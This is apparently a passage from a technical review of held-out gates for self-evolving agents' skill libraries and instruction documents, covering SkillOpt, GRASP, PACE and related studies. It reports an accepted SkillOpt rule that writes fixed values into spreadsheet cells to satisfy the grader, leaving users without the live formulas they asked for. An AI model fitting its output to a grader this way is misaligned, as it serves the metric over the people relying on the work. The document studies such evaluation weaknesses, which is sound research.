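
A single skill $s$ harms a task $\tau$ if $g(\{s\},\tau) < 0$. This definition is broad, because a skill that fixes ten tasks and breaks one still counts as harmful on that one. The gate instead uses the average over many tasks.

Skills can also conflict. Two skills $a$ and $b$ may each be harmless alone, with $g(\{a\},\tau) \ge 0$ and $g(\{b\},\tau) \ge 0$, and still do harm together:

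$$g(\{a,b\},\tau) < 0.$$

For example, one skill might tell the agent to save a backup before changing a file, and another might tell it to process every file in the folder. Either is fine alone, but together they could make the agent process its own backups. Testing skills one at a time can't reveal this kind of problem.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, measured how much a skill's value depends on the rest of the pool. They removed skills one at a time from an agent that answers questions about long conversations. The skill for storing new facts added 8.4 points in the full pool, but only 1.8 points after they removed the skill for recording relationships. Even with 314 questions, they could measure one skill's effect only to within about 4 points.

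They also tested a gate that accepted a new skill whenever the pool's average reward on recent training tasks rose. It accepted 6 of 12 proposals, and together the accepted skills lowered the average score across three benchmarks by 1.4 points. Scores fell by more than 3 points on two of the benchmarks and rose by 2.5 on the third. Because this gate used training scores, the result doesn't show that a held-out gate would have accepted the same skills.

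A flaw can also pass from one skill to another. Let $M_r$ be the pool after round $r$, $S_r$ the skills that the model writes in that round, and $G$ the gate. Then

$$M_r = M_{r-1} \cup G(S_r), \qquad S_r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid M_{r-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the process that writes the skills. The second expression means that new skills depend on the existing pool. Old skills shape the runs that the model learns from, and the model also has them in its context when it writes new ones.

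Shang and colleagues give an example from the unscreened run. In round 3, the model wrote a flawed skill for resolving conflicts in git, a program that tracks versions of files. In round 4, it derived two more skills from the first, for merging versions and for rebasing them (reapplying changes on top of a newer version). These two stayed in the pool after the team deleted the original, and the agent failed 4 of the 7 git tasks in the test split. The later skills plausibly inherited the original's flaw, but the failure count is weak evidence that they did harm, because the agent failed at a higher rate with only its starting skills (17 of all 25 test tasks).

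Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, looked for inherited flaws in stored skills across six combinations of model and benchmark. They flagged a skill if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved that skill. In most combinations, skills with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 percentage points. This is only a correlation, since a group of hard tasks, for instance, could make both a skill and its descendants look bad. In *SkillFlow*, too, later tasks often inherited the flaw of an incorrect early skill.

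A wrong skill may do little immediate harm. When Wang, Panaganti and Zhou gave an agent deliberately wrong skills for 30 AppWorld tasks, it solved 20%, one task fewer than the 23% it solved without skills. With correct skills it solved 40%. The test doesn't cover what happens when a model later writes new skills from those runs.

### Four checks before a skill takes effect

In the screened run, a new skill started outside the agent's prompt and had to pass four checks to enter it.

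1. **Format.** A program checks that the skill has all the required fields and that each holds the right type of content.
2. **Replay.** The agent attempts the 14 selection tasks with the current pool, and again with the new skill added. The skill passes if the average score doesn't fall.
3. **Review.** A model reads the skill and looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills, and unsafe advice.
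4. **Joint selection.** Starting from an empty set, the program repeatedly adds the skill that most improves the score of the set as a whole. It averages three replays for each set it tries, and stops when no remaining skill helps.

A rejected skill never reaches the agent's prompt, so the agent can't follow it and later skills can't copy it.

The replay is a held-out gate applied to one skill at a time. It accepts ties because the scores are noisy and because a skill that makes no difference alone may help in combination with others. But with 14 tasks, each task is worth about 7 points. By the same calculation as in the earlier 18-task example, a single replay would accept about 29% of skills that lower the true score by 10 points.

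Some of those 14 selection tasks may also have been faulty. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the benchmark, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems as outdated external software, unsuitable resource limits, and instructions that didn't match the tests. If the faults were spread evenly, they affected about four of the 14 tasks.

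Joint selection gives each skill a second test. It can accept a skill that helps only alongside one already in the set, but it will not accept two new skills that help only together, because neither improves the score when the program tries it without the other. Shang and colleagues present the procedure as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the best set.

Screening also takes more compute than the paper suggests. The paper counts replay as free of model calls, but replaying a task means running the agent, which calls the model at every turn. The screened agent used 0.77 to 0.94 million tokens per run, so one replay of 14 tasks takes roughly 12 million. The paper also estimates that joint selection among 15 skills takes at most 14 evaluations, but finding the best addition at every step could take up to 120.

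Screening later saves some of the tokens it uses, because a smaller pool makes a shorter prompt. By round 5 the screened agent used 0.94 million tokens per run, compared with 1.19 million for the unscreened one. Replaying 179 skills, the number in the unscreened pool, would take about 2 billion tokens, which the savings would offset after roughly 8,000 runs. For a developer with fewer tasks, the reason to screen is the higher score.

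### What each check contributed

Shang and colleagues repeated the five rounds with one check missing at a time. The scores are again from the 50 training tasks.

| Gate | Score after round 5 | Skills in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
| No review | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay | 62% | 45 |

Removing the replay caused the largest loss, 10 points. Without it, a correctly formatted skill with no false statements passes all the checks on individual skills, even if it makes the agent worse.

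The 10 points are the gain from adding individual replay to joint selection, since the version without replay still used joint selection to choose skills by their scores on the 14 selection tasks. The ablation doesn't show how the gate would perform without any held-out testing. The unscreened run had no held-out test and ended at 50%, but it also lacked the format check and the review.

Removing joint selection lowered the score by 8 points and left 21 more skills in the pool. Shang and colleagues treat this as their clearest evidence that individually harmless skills conflict. But some of the extra skills may have been harmful on their own and passed a 14-task replay by luck. Joint selection would have removed many of those too, so the drop probably reflects both conflicts between skills and skills that were harmful on their own.

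The other two checks made less difference. The format check accounted for 2 points, or one task, which could easily be noise. Shang and colleagues say that the agent mostly ignored or repaired badly formatted skills. The review accounted for 4 points, or two tasks.

A review may help more when it is the only check. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou had GPT-5.5 assess every new skill before it entered a pool for WebShop, and the final success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But skills that passed the review could still do harm. Adding the selected skills to a different agent, which keeps records of past runs and writes temporary guidance for each new task, lowered that agent's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

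That agent defends against inherited errors differently, by discarding its guidance after each task. When Wang, Panaganti and Zhou stored the guidance for reuse instead, success fell in all four settings they tried, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. Discarding guidance doesn't remove the problem completely, because bad advice can still influence a run, and the agent may later learn from the record of that run. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found a similar effect in a driving agent, which performed worse when it reused its own past runs than when those runs were replaced with correct ones.

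### Deleting skills and restoring an earlier pool

Shang and colleagues also tried to repair the unscreened pool after round 5, when its score had fallen 12.3 points, from 62.3% to 50.0%. They first deleted eight skills that they had identified as sources of harm, which recovered 1.7 points. They then deleted the skills descended from those eight, which recovered another 5.0 points but required a record of ancestry that real systems usually don't keep. Neither deletion recovered the remaining 5.6 points, and the paper concludes that the damage is irreversible.

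The experiment suggests that deleting a few skills known to be harmful is a poor repair, but the pool can still be restored to its earlier state. Because the unscreened run only added skills and the model's weights never changed, deleting the 74 skills added after round 3 would have left exactly the pool that scored 62%. The team would have needed to know only the round in which each skill was added, not its ancestry. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou make the related point that a deleted skill's influence "need not be irreversible" when its descendants remain.

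So the team's deletions missed some of what had lowered the score, but the unrecovered 5.6 points are not permanently lost. The pool may have contained other harmful skills that nobody had identified. Chance could also account for part of the gap, since 5.6 points is about three tasks.

The size of the pool may also matter. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, tested agents as their supply of skills grew. The skills came from procedures in the original benchmarks' prompts, so they were not copying each other's mistakes. Performance on earlier tasks still fell by 13.8%. These agents had to look up skills in a growing collection, while the Tencent agent had all its skills in its prompt, but in both cases the relevant advice became a smaller part of what was available. Zhang, Cui and colleagues, in *Library Drift*, also blame unlimited growth for worse retrieval and stalled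 performance.

Simply limiting the size of a skill library also has risks. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a mathematics agent that discarded its least-used skills whenever its library was full. As the agent moved on to new topics, it lost skills it had needed for earlier ones, and its algebra score declined.

The paper's definition of inheritance is also too broad to guide a clean-up. It counts a skill as a descendant of every skill that was in the model's context when the model wrote it. In the unscreened run, the whole pool was in context, so every skill from rounds 2 to 5 would count as a descendant of every skill from round 1. The team must have used a narrower definition to decide what to delete. Deleting descendants also doesn't always help, because a skill can inherit a flaw and still do more good than harm.

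Several systems save earlier versions so that a developer can go back to them. Lin and colleagues store each change to their agent in git. Their program undoes changes that fail in the next round and at the end returns the version with the best score. *ChronoMem* (2026) can restore an agent's entire memory to an earlier state, which avoids having to find every affected entry. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability.

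Restoring an old version discards any good skills added later, and the developer needs reliable scores to choose the version. The round-3 pool would still contain the flawed git skill, and growing it again without a gate could produce the same descendants. The developer would also have to set aside the records of later runs, or a model might relearn the same mistakes from them. Restoring the instructions also doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to outside systems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends testing the recovery procedure and identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes into use.

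The stronger argument for screening is that, at least on the training tasks, the screened pool reached 72%, while restoring the best unscreened pool would bring the agent back only to 62%.

### Results on fresh tasks

On the 25 test tasks, the screened pool raised Hy3's score from 32% to 44%. This 12-point gain amounts to three tasks and is less than half the 26-point gain on the training tasks. The team also gave the same pool to four other models, which gained between 8 and 16 points. The improvement in all five models is encouraging, but they all worked on the same 25 tasks, so their results are not independent confirmations.

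The paper gives no overall test score for the unscreened pool, so the screened pool's 22-point lead after round 5 is known only for the training tasks. It's unclear how much of that lead would remain on new Terminal-Bench tasks.

A rerun by Wang, Zhu and colleagues gives reason for caution about such leads. They tested Lin and colleagues' method, with one component disabled, on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Lin and colleagues had reported an improvement from 69.7% to 77.0% on the tasks they used for revising the agent. In the rerun, which averaged three models and also used test results as feedback, the score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Running the unchanged agent five times on each task and keeping any attempt that passed gave 82.0%. This needs each task's tests at the time of use, so it can't replace better instructions, but it shows how much of an apparent gain can come from extra attempts.

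Shang and colleagues also compared both pools on 200 tasks from NL2Bash, a benchmark in which the agent turns a request into a single command. The agent solved 57.5% of the tasks with the starting skills, 65.5% with the unscreened pool and 69.0% with the screened pool. The unscreened pool came from round 5, after its Terminal-Bench score had fallen, but the agent still solved 16 more tasks with it than with the starting skills. Shang and colleagues suggest that short tasks involve few skills, so conflicts between skills are less likely to matter. The agent solved only seven more tasks with the screened pool than with the unscreened one, a difference that could be due to chance, but the screened pool had 37 skills instead of 179.

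## SkillOpt: accepting only edits that raise a held-out score

The Tencent agent's replay check passed any skill that didn't lower the score. SkillOpt, which Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and three Chinese universities published in May 2026, applies a stricter rule to revisions of a single skill document. A new version replaces the current one only if it scores higher on the selection split. Agents with the resulting documents did much better than agents with none. The rule's contribution is less clear, because the paper includes no run without it.

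### From a failed run to an accepted edit

SkillOpt uses two models. The *target model* works on the tasks, and its weights never change. The *optimizer model*, usually GPT-5.5, reads records of the target model's runs and edits the document. Before the first round, the program scores a short starting document on the selection split and stores the score. Each round then has six steps.

1. The target model attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default, with the current document in its prompt.
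2. The program separates failures from successes and divides each into groups of eight runs. The optimizer model looks for patterns that several runs in a group share, and proposes passages to add, replace or delete.
3. The optimizer model merges the proposals and removes duplicates and contradictions. Corrections based on failures take priority over advice based on successes.
4. It ranks the merged edits and keeps only the top few. The cap starts at four edits and falls to two over the run.
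5. The program applies these edits, and the target model attempts the whole selection split with the resulting candidate.
6. If the candidate's score is strictly higher than the stored one, the candidate becomes the current document and its score becomes the stored score. Otherwise the current document stays.

Yang and colleagues compare the cap to a learning rate, the setting that limits how much one training step can change a neural network. Making only a few edits at a time leaves most of the document intact, whereas a full rewrite might delete rules that work.

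One rule from SpreadsheetBench shows how an edit is accepted. In this benchmark, the agent changes workbooks with Python code, and the grader reads the values in the cells. If a task mentions a lookup formula, the agent may write the formula and stop. The cell then has no stored value until Excel recalculates the file, so the grader finds no answer. When several runs in a group fail this way, the optimizer model can propose a rule to compute the result in Python and write the plain value into the cell. If the rule survives the merge and ranks among the top edits, it goes into a candidate document with up to three others. If the current document solved 16 of about 40 selection tasks, the candidate must solve at least 17 to be accepted.

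This rule reached the final document. In the run Yang and colleagues describe, the test score rose from 40.4% to 78.9%, though other accepted rules also contributed. The rule also suits the grader better than it suits some users. A person who asks for a formula often wants one that updates when the data change, but this agent would leave a fixed number. Held-out tasks scored by the same grader cannot reveal that problem.

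The gate compares only totals, so a candidate that fixes three tasks and breaks two still passes, a weakness that *SAGE* addresses.

### Rejected edits and the end-of-epoch update

When a candidate fails, the program stores its edits, the drop in score and the failures that prompted those edits in a buffer. The optimizer model reads this buffer in later rounds of the same epoch (one pass through the training split) so that it can avoid proposing the same edits again.

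The buffer can also steer the optimizer model away from good edits. A candidate may combine three useful edits with one harmful one, and the gate accepts or rejects all four together. *EVISKILL* (2026), another method for revising skill documents, handles this by replaying edits from a rejected candidate on the situations they were meant to fix. It provisionally keeps the edits that help, but they reach the final document only if a later candidate passes the full test.

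SkillOpt makes a slower kind of revision at the end of each epoch, starting with the second. The target model attempts the same 20 training tasks with the previous epoch's document and with the current one. The optimizer model compares the results and writes general guidance into a protected block that ordinary edits can't change. It also keeps notes on which kinds of edits have worked, but these never enter the target model's prompt.

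According to the paper, the guidance must pass the same gate as any other edit. But Microsoft's *SkillOpt Documentation & Reproduction Guide* describes a default setting in the released code that inserts the guidance into both the current and the best document without testing it. If the published runs used this setting, the block written after the last epoch went into the final document without a selection test.

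### The reported gains

Yang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, and also ran GPT-5.5 on five of the benchmarks inside two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. SkillOpt had the best score or tied for it in all 52 comparisons. The table shows test scores for GPT-5.5 in direct chat, where the average rose from 58.8 without a skill document to 82.3 with SkillOpt.

| Benchmark | Type of task | No document | Best other method | SkillOpt | Accepted updates |
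|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Questions with search results | 77.7 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 4 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Workbook editing | 41.8 | 73.6 | 80.7 | 4 |
| OfficeQA | Questions about office documents | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 1 |
| DocVQA | Questions about document images | 78.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 3 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | Advanced mathematics, multiple choice | 37.6 | 52.0 | 66.9 | 1 |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 83.6 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 2 |

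An accepted update is a candidate that passed the gate, so it can contain up to four separate edits.

SkillOpt's scores on SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench are probably a little high, because they equal the best test results from experiments that varied its settings. With the default settings, SkillOpt scored 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3. If the team chose the settings by test score, the test split became a second selection split for those benchmarks. With the default results, the average would be 80.8, and SkillOpt would still lead on all three.

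The starting document matters more, because the 23.5-point gain is relative to an agent with no document, while each run began with one of 16 to 516 tokens. The paper also reports the training tokens used per point gained. Dividing the total training tokens by this figure implies gains of 6.4 points on LiveMathematicianBench, about 19 on OfficeQA and 3.7 on ALFWorld, far below the 29.3, 39.0 and 11.9 over no document. The per-point figures therefore probably measure improvement over the starting document. Such gains average 12 or 13 points across the six benchmarks, so roughly half of the 23.5-point gain may have come from text that the team wrote before training.

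The rest still looks like a real improvement, at least on some benchmarks. A spreadsheet document that SkillOpt produced inside Codex raised GPT-5.5's score inside Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8. Lucky scores on 40 selection tasks could not explain a gain that large in a different program.

### A document that nobody tested

Untested instructions can greatly lower an agent's score. In one of the methods compared, GPT-5.5 wrote a skill document from a general description of the benchmark, and nobody revised it or checked whether it helped. With such a document, GPT-5.4's score on OfficeQA fell from 50.0 to 20.4, and GPT-5.2's fell from 34.9 to 14.0.

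A document written the same way raised GPT-5.5's own score on OfficeQA from 33.1 to 51.7. A document's effect therefore depends on the model that uses it and is hard to judge by reading. Expert authors had the same problem with their ALFWorld document, which raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 16.4.

Such large losses were unusual. The one-shot documents lowered the score in 11 of the 52 comparisons, mostly by a few points. Even a gate with few tasks would almost certainly have rejected the worst document, because a 30-point drop means failing seven or eight more of the roughly 25 selection tasks on OfficeQA. But unlike these documents, SkillOpt's candidates make a few changes to a working text, and the optimizer model that writes them has seen real runs. The drop to 20.4 therefore doesn't show how much harm SkillOpt's edits would do without a gate.

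### The missing experiment

Yang and colleagues removed several parts of SkillOpt to measure what each contributed.

| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMathematicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No cap on edits | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| No rejected-edit buffer | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No optimizer notes | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
| No notes or end-of-epoch update | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

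Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The default cap of four edits scored 61.3 on LiveMathematicianBench here, but 56.5 in a separate experiment on the size of the cap. Another experiment varied the number of tasks per batch. LiveMathematicianBench has only 35 training tasks, so batches of 40, of 56 and of the whole training split should all contain the same tasks, yet the scores were 61.3, 56.5 and 53.2. The cap and the buffer may well help, but a loss of two to four points on this benchmark isn't enough to establish that. SearchQA has a much larger test split, so its results are better evidence for a small benefit.

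The only large effect is on SpreadsheetBench, where removing both the notes and the end-of-epoch update lowered the score by 22.5 points. Removing the notes alone lowered it by only 1.8 points, so the update seems to account for most of the loss. By default, SkillOpt's released code doesn't apply the held-out test to this update, so the document's most valuable text for that benchmark may have been added without being tested.

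None of these experiments removes the gate, so the paper's case for it is indirect. Microsoft's guide describes the gate as mandatory, and the released code stops with an error if a developer turns it off.

Yang and colleagues treat the small number of accepted updates as direct evidence that the gate is "doing real work". But this rule would accept few candidates even if all of them were worthless. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the starting document, so that scores differ only by luck. The stored score is always the highest so far. The $k$-th candidate passes only if its score is the highest of $k+1$ scores, which has probability $1/(k+1)$. Among $n$ candidates, the expected number of acceptances is

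$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Four epochs produce about 4 candidates on LiveMathematicianBench, 8 on SpreadsheetBench and 40 on SearchQA. Luck alone would lead to about 1.3, 1.8 and 3.3 acceptances, or slightly fewer because ties are rejected. SkillOpt accepted 1, 4 and 4. The SpreadsheetBench count is higher than expected from luck, but the other two are about what worthless edits would produce.

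The same calculation shows an advantage of storing the incumbent's score. A gate that rescored the incumbent each time would accept nearly half of 40 worthless candidates, while SkillOpt would accept about three. But a lucky stored score can block a later edit that really helps.

Selection scores and test scores also rose together over the epochs, which suggests that the documents the gate accepted work on new tasks. But a single large early improvement would produce the same pattern, so the shared rise doesn't show that the gate can distinguish a slightly better document from a slightly worse one.

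Comparisons with other methods don't isolate the gate's effect either. With GPT-5.5, Trace2Skill, which extracts lessons from past runs without a gate, averaged 71.3 across the six benchmarks. GEPA, which scores its candidates on held-out tasks, averaged 73.4, and the documents written by human experts averaged 73.7. SkillOpt scored higher than all three, but it also differs from them in how it groups runs, limits edits and keeps track of failures.

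Work that builds on SkillOpt hasn't filled the gap. *Agentic Skill Optimization over Lie Algebroids* (2026) includes a run of the original code on SearchQA, with eight training tasks and eight selection tasks. The gate blocked one edit that would have lowered the selection score, as the rule guarantees, but eight tasks are too few to show whether the edit was truly harmful.

### A gate ablation in another system

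Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that SkillOpt lacks in *GRASP*. Their system keeps a small library of skills, and a model proposes up to four edits after each batch of tasks. The agent tries each edit on 36 other tasks, half of which it had solved before and half it had failed. The program applies the best edit only if it produces a net gain and breaks no more previously solved tasks than a rerun of the current library does.

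In the main benchmark, MedAgentBench, an agent looks up and changes patient records on a simulated hospital server. The table shows average test scores for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

| How the system chose edits | Test score |
|---|---|
| By measured results | 88.8 |
| By the skill-writing model's preference | 70.8 |
| At random | 67.2 |
| Applied all four | 63.5 |
| Applied the only one proposed | 40.1 |
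| No skills | 40.6 |

The comparison with random choice is the cleanest because both versions wrote several candidates and ran the same tests. The version that chose at random, ignoring the results, scored 21.6 points lower, so the extra computation can't explain the gain. Both scores are averages over three runs, and the random version varied by about 10 points between runs, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

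The variants without a gate still had some protection, because the program measured validation accuracy after every epoch and restored the best version of the library at the end. Even so, the variant with one proposal per batch and no gate produced a library no better than having no skills.

Moll and colleagues also added their gate to five other methods, most of which accumulate notes or rules. All five improved on familiar types of tasks, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none improved on new types. Moll and colleagues conclude that a gate works best with a small library in which the model can change or delete old entries. SkillOpt's document meets that description, so a gate probably helps there too. The benefit could be much larger or smaller, though, because their gate has an extra condition on broken tasks and their library starts empty.

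### How many tasks decide

SkillOpt's selection splits range from very small to fairly large. SkillOpt mentions two ratios for dividing tasks into training, selection and test sets, 2:1:7 and 4:1:5. Both assign a tenth of the tasks to selection, so the choice between them doesn't affect the gate on a given benchmark.

The main experiments fit a 2:1:7 split. On LiveMathematicianBench, that split gives about 18 selection tasks, as in the earlier worked example, and 124 test tasks. The default score of 61.3% is 76 out of 124. The 4:1:5 split applies to an experiment on the amount of training data. The best score in that experiment, 70.5%, is 62 out of 88 test tasks, and no whole number out of 124 gives that percentage.

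By the same reasoning, the gate used about 25 tasks on OfficeQA, 40 on SpreadsheetBench and 200 on SearchQA. ALFWorld has its own split, with 140 selection tasks. One task changes the score by 5.6 points on LiveMathematicianBench and by half a point on SearchQA.

Eighteen tasks are enough to detect a very large improvement. For example, an edit that fixes 35% of tasks and breaks 5% would almost always pass. But eighteen is far too few to judge the small refinements that follow once the document covers the obvious mistakes. An agent with a weak starting document has many large improvements available, so SkillOpt's results on such agents provide little evidence of how the gate performs later.

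### A rerun from a better starting point

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, tested SkillOpt on longer tasks. They started it from a good document, a public, hand-written procedure that requires a complete check before the agent reports that it is done. They used two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, and ran each final document three times on the test tasks.

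| Benchmark | Selection tasks | DeepSeek, before and after | Luna, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9 | 75.9 → 64.8 | 68.6 → 68.6 |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 30 | 76.4 → 79.1 | 69.3 → 63.1 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 30 | 45.0 → 41.7 | 37.2 → 42.8 |

SkillOpt raised the score in two cases, lowered it in three, and returned the starting document in one. Some of these changes are small or noisy. The 11-point loss on Terminal-Bench is a difference of six attempts out of 54, on 18 test tasks. Every document that SkillOpt changed had outscored the starting document on the selection split, but together their test scores show no sign of a general improvement. Two other methods, GEPA and SkillAdam, did about as well. The average gain over all 16 documents that the three methods learned was 0.1 points.

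Zhou and colleagues tested the gate on worthless edits by simulating candidates identical to the starting document. A rule that accepts any higher score would pass such a candidate 24% to 41% of the time. Simulating full runs with the real number of candidates often produced selection gains as large as those SkillOpt and GEPA reported.

The same pattern appears in individual tasks. On the selection split, which the gate used to choose documents, the agent newly solved 12.5% of tasks with documents from SkillOpt and GEPA and newly failed 2.7%, so gains were more than four times as common as losses. On the fresh tasks of the test split, it newly solved 8.9% and newly failed 6.9%, so gains and losses were nearly equal.

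This is consistent with the gains Yang and colleagues found. When Zhou and colleagues gave Luna a three-word starting document, SkillOpt raised Luna's score on AutomationBench by 18.3 points, but only to the level of the run that began with the hand-written document. SkillOpt seems good at supplying missing basic instructions, and much less reliable at improving instructions that already work.

The gate would be more selective if a candidate also had to beat the current document in a second run. Zhou and colleagues estimate that only 6% to 17% of unchanged candidates would then pass. The gate would still accept 55% to 94% of edits that truly solve two more selection tasks. Only candidates that win the first run would need the second.

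### Accept and reject counts in Regimes

SkillOpt reports how many updates were accepted but doesn't fully account for the rejections. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) does so for a similar loop, in which an agent answers questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. In each of five runs, a program uses fixed rules to sort the failures on 50 questions by cause, and a model then writes a repair, usually a change to the prompt. The repair must pass a code check, a trial run, a test on the same 50 questions, and finally a test on 100 held-out questions. The held-out test also accepts repairs that leave the score unchanged.

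Of 44 candidates, one failed the code check, 27 failed on the 50 questions used to write them, and two failed on the held-out questions. The other 14 passed. The test on the original questions accounted for 27 of the 30 rejections in these five runs, although Nakajima credits the held-out gate with rejecting many overfit repairs.

Testing a repair first on the questions that prompted it can save a run on the held-out set, because a repair that doesn't help even on those questions is unlikely to help elsewhere. SkillOpt has no such step and tests every new candidate on the full selection split.

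The last gate passed 14 of 16 repairs. The repairs may have been good, but a gate that accepts ties would also pass more than half of all neutral ones. In four runs, accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 5 to 10 points. The fifth run accepted six repairs, more than any other, but gained one point because it corrected seven answers and broke six. Nakajima concludes that the threshold of zero was too low and proposes requiring a small gain and stopping when progress ends.

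All of these gains were measured on the same 100 questions the gate used. There was no separate test split, so the figures are probably somewhat too high, especially for the runs that accepted several repairs.

### Training cost and automatic scoring

Training one document for GPT-5.5 took from 20.8 million tokens on OfficeQA to 213.8 million on SearchQA. The gate can account for much of this. An epoch on SearchQA has 400 training attempts and about ten candidates, and each new candidate needs about 200 selection attempts, so testing the edits takes roughly five times as many attempts as collecting the evidence for them. On SpreadsheetBench, with about 80 training tasks and two candidates per epoch, testing and collecting evidence take about the same number of attempts.

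Yang and colleagues point out that a developer pays this cost only once and that the finished document is short, at most 1,995 tokens in these runs. But a document can change how long the agent works. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek, agents read 22% to 43% more input with SkillOpt's documents than with the starting document. About half of the rules that the three methods added for this model told the agent to recheck its work. Rechecking added steps, and the model reread the whole conversation at each step. SkillOpt's gate measures only success, so it accepts an edit that raises the score slightly even if the agent has to work much longer.

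The gate also needs a score for every selection attempt. All six of SkillOpt's benchmarks have automatic graders, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended work would need human or model judges. According to Microsoft's guide, a gate based on right-or-wrong scores may reject every candidate when the selection split is small. The guide includes a version that uses continuous scores, which can give partial credit.

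Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, studied whether a language model judge could replace the automatic grader. They recorded a judge's scores during real optimization runs, without using them in any decision, and compared them with the correct answers. When the judge had little competence at the task, its scores separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. Above that level of competence, the scores became useful, but the judge's benchmark accuracy overstated how well it would do. A developer who wants to use a judge can first run the same check on a sample of tasks with known answers.

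## PACE: how reusing a small test set lets chance edits through

SkillOpt scores every candidate in a run on the same selection split. Most systems with a held-out gate do the same, because developers rarely have a steady supply of fresh tasks with known answers. ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, argues that this practice makes the simple gate unreliable. In one experiment, small models revised their own prompts using 40 selection tasks, in a setting where no large improvement was available. The simple gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false acceptances. PACE, ZayxShawn's proposed replacement, accepted almost nothing.

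### Many tests and no correction

A researcher who tests 100 useless drugs at the usual 5% significance level can expect about five to look effective. Statisticians call this *multiple testing* and correct for it by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The simple gate doesn't correct for this, and each of its tests is much less strict than a 5% test. On 40 tasks, it would accept the neutral edit from the earlier worked example about 43% of the time.

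ZayxShawn compares the simple gate to a researcher who keeps testing hypotheses on one dataset and reports whatever comes out positive. This comparison combines two problems. Making many attempts would produce false acceptances even if every candidate faced new tasks. Reusing the same 40 selection tasks also lets the instructions gradually adapt to them. None of the PACE experiments gave the simple gate fresh tasks each round, so they can't show how many false acceptances reuse adds.

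The standard corrections don't suit a revision loop well. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, but a developer may not know in advance how many rounds a run will last. The correction also makes real improvements hard to accept. Using new tasks every round would solve the reuse problem, but they are expensive, and the simple gate would still accept many worthless edits.

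### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A held-out score is a fair estimate only if what is being scored doesn't depend on the held-out items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who breaks this condition. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training half and the holdout half, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the 10,000 holdout examples because the analyst had already used them to choose the attributes.

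Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn about the holdout set. For each question, it compares the training average with the holdout average. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout items. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

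Thresholdout nearly eliminated the overfitting in the simulation. In theory, the number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the constants in the proof are so large that keeping 50 answers within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, would take over a million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, and their own simulation used looser settings.

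Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so an entrant can't learn from small fluctuations. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of

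$$\left(\frac{\log (kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

On a leaderboard that publishes every score, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. SkillOpt's stored score works much like a Ladder without the margin.

The proof counts the sequences of feedback an entrant could receive. There are relatively few if the entrant learns only when a score improved and by how many steps. Each leads to one sequence of submissions, so a test set large enough to score all of those submissions accurately will also be accurate for the ones the entrant makes.

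### Why benchmarks survived years of reuse

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for about a decade, which should have caused severe overfitting. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

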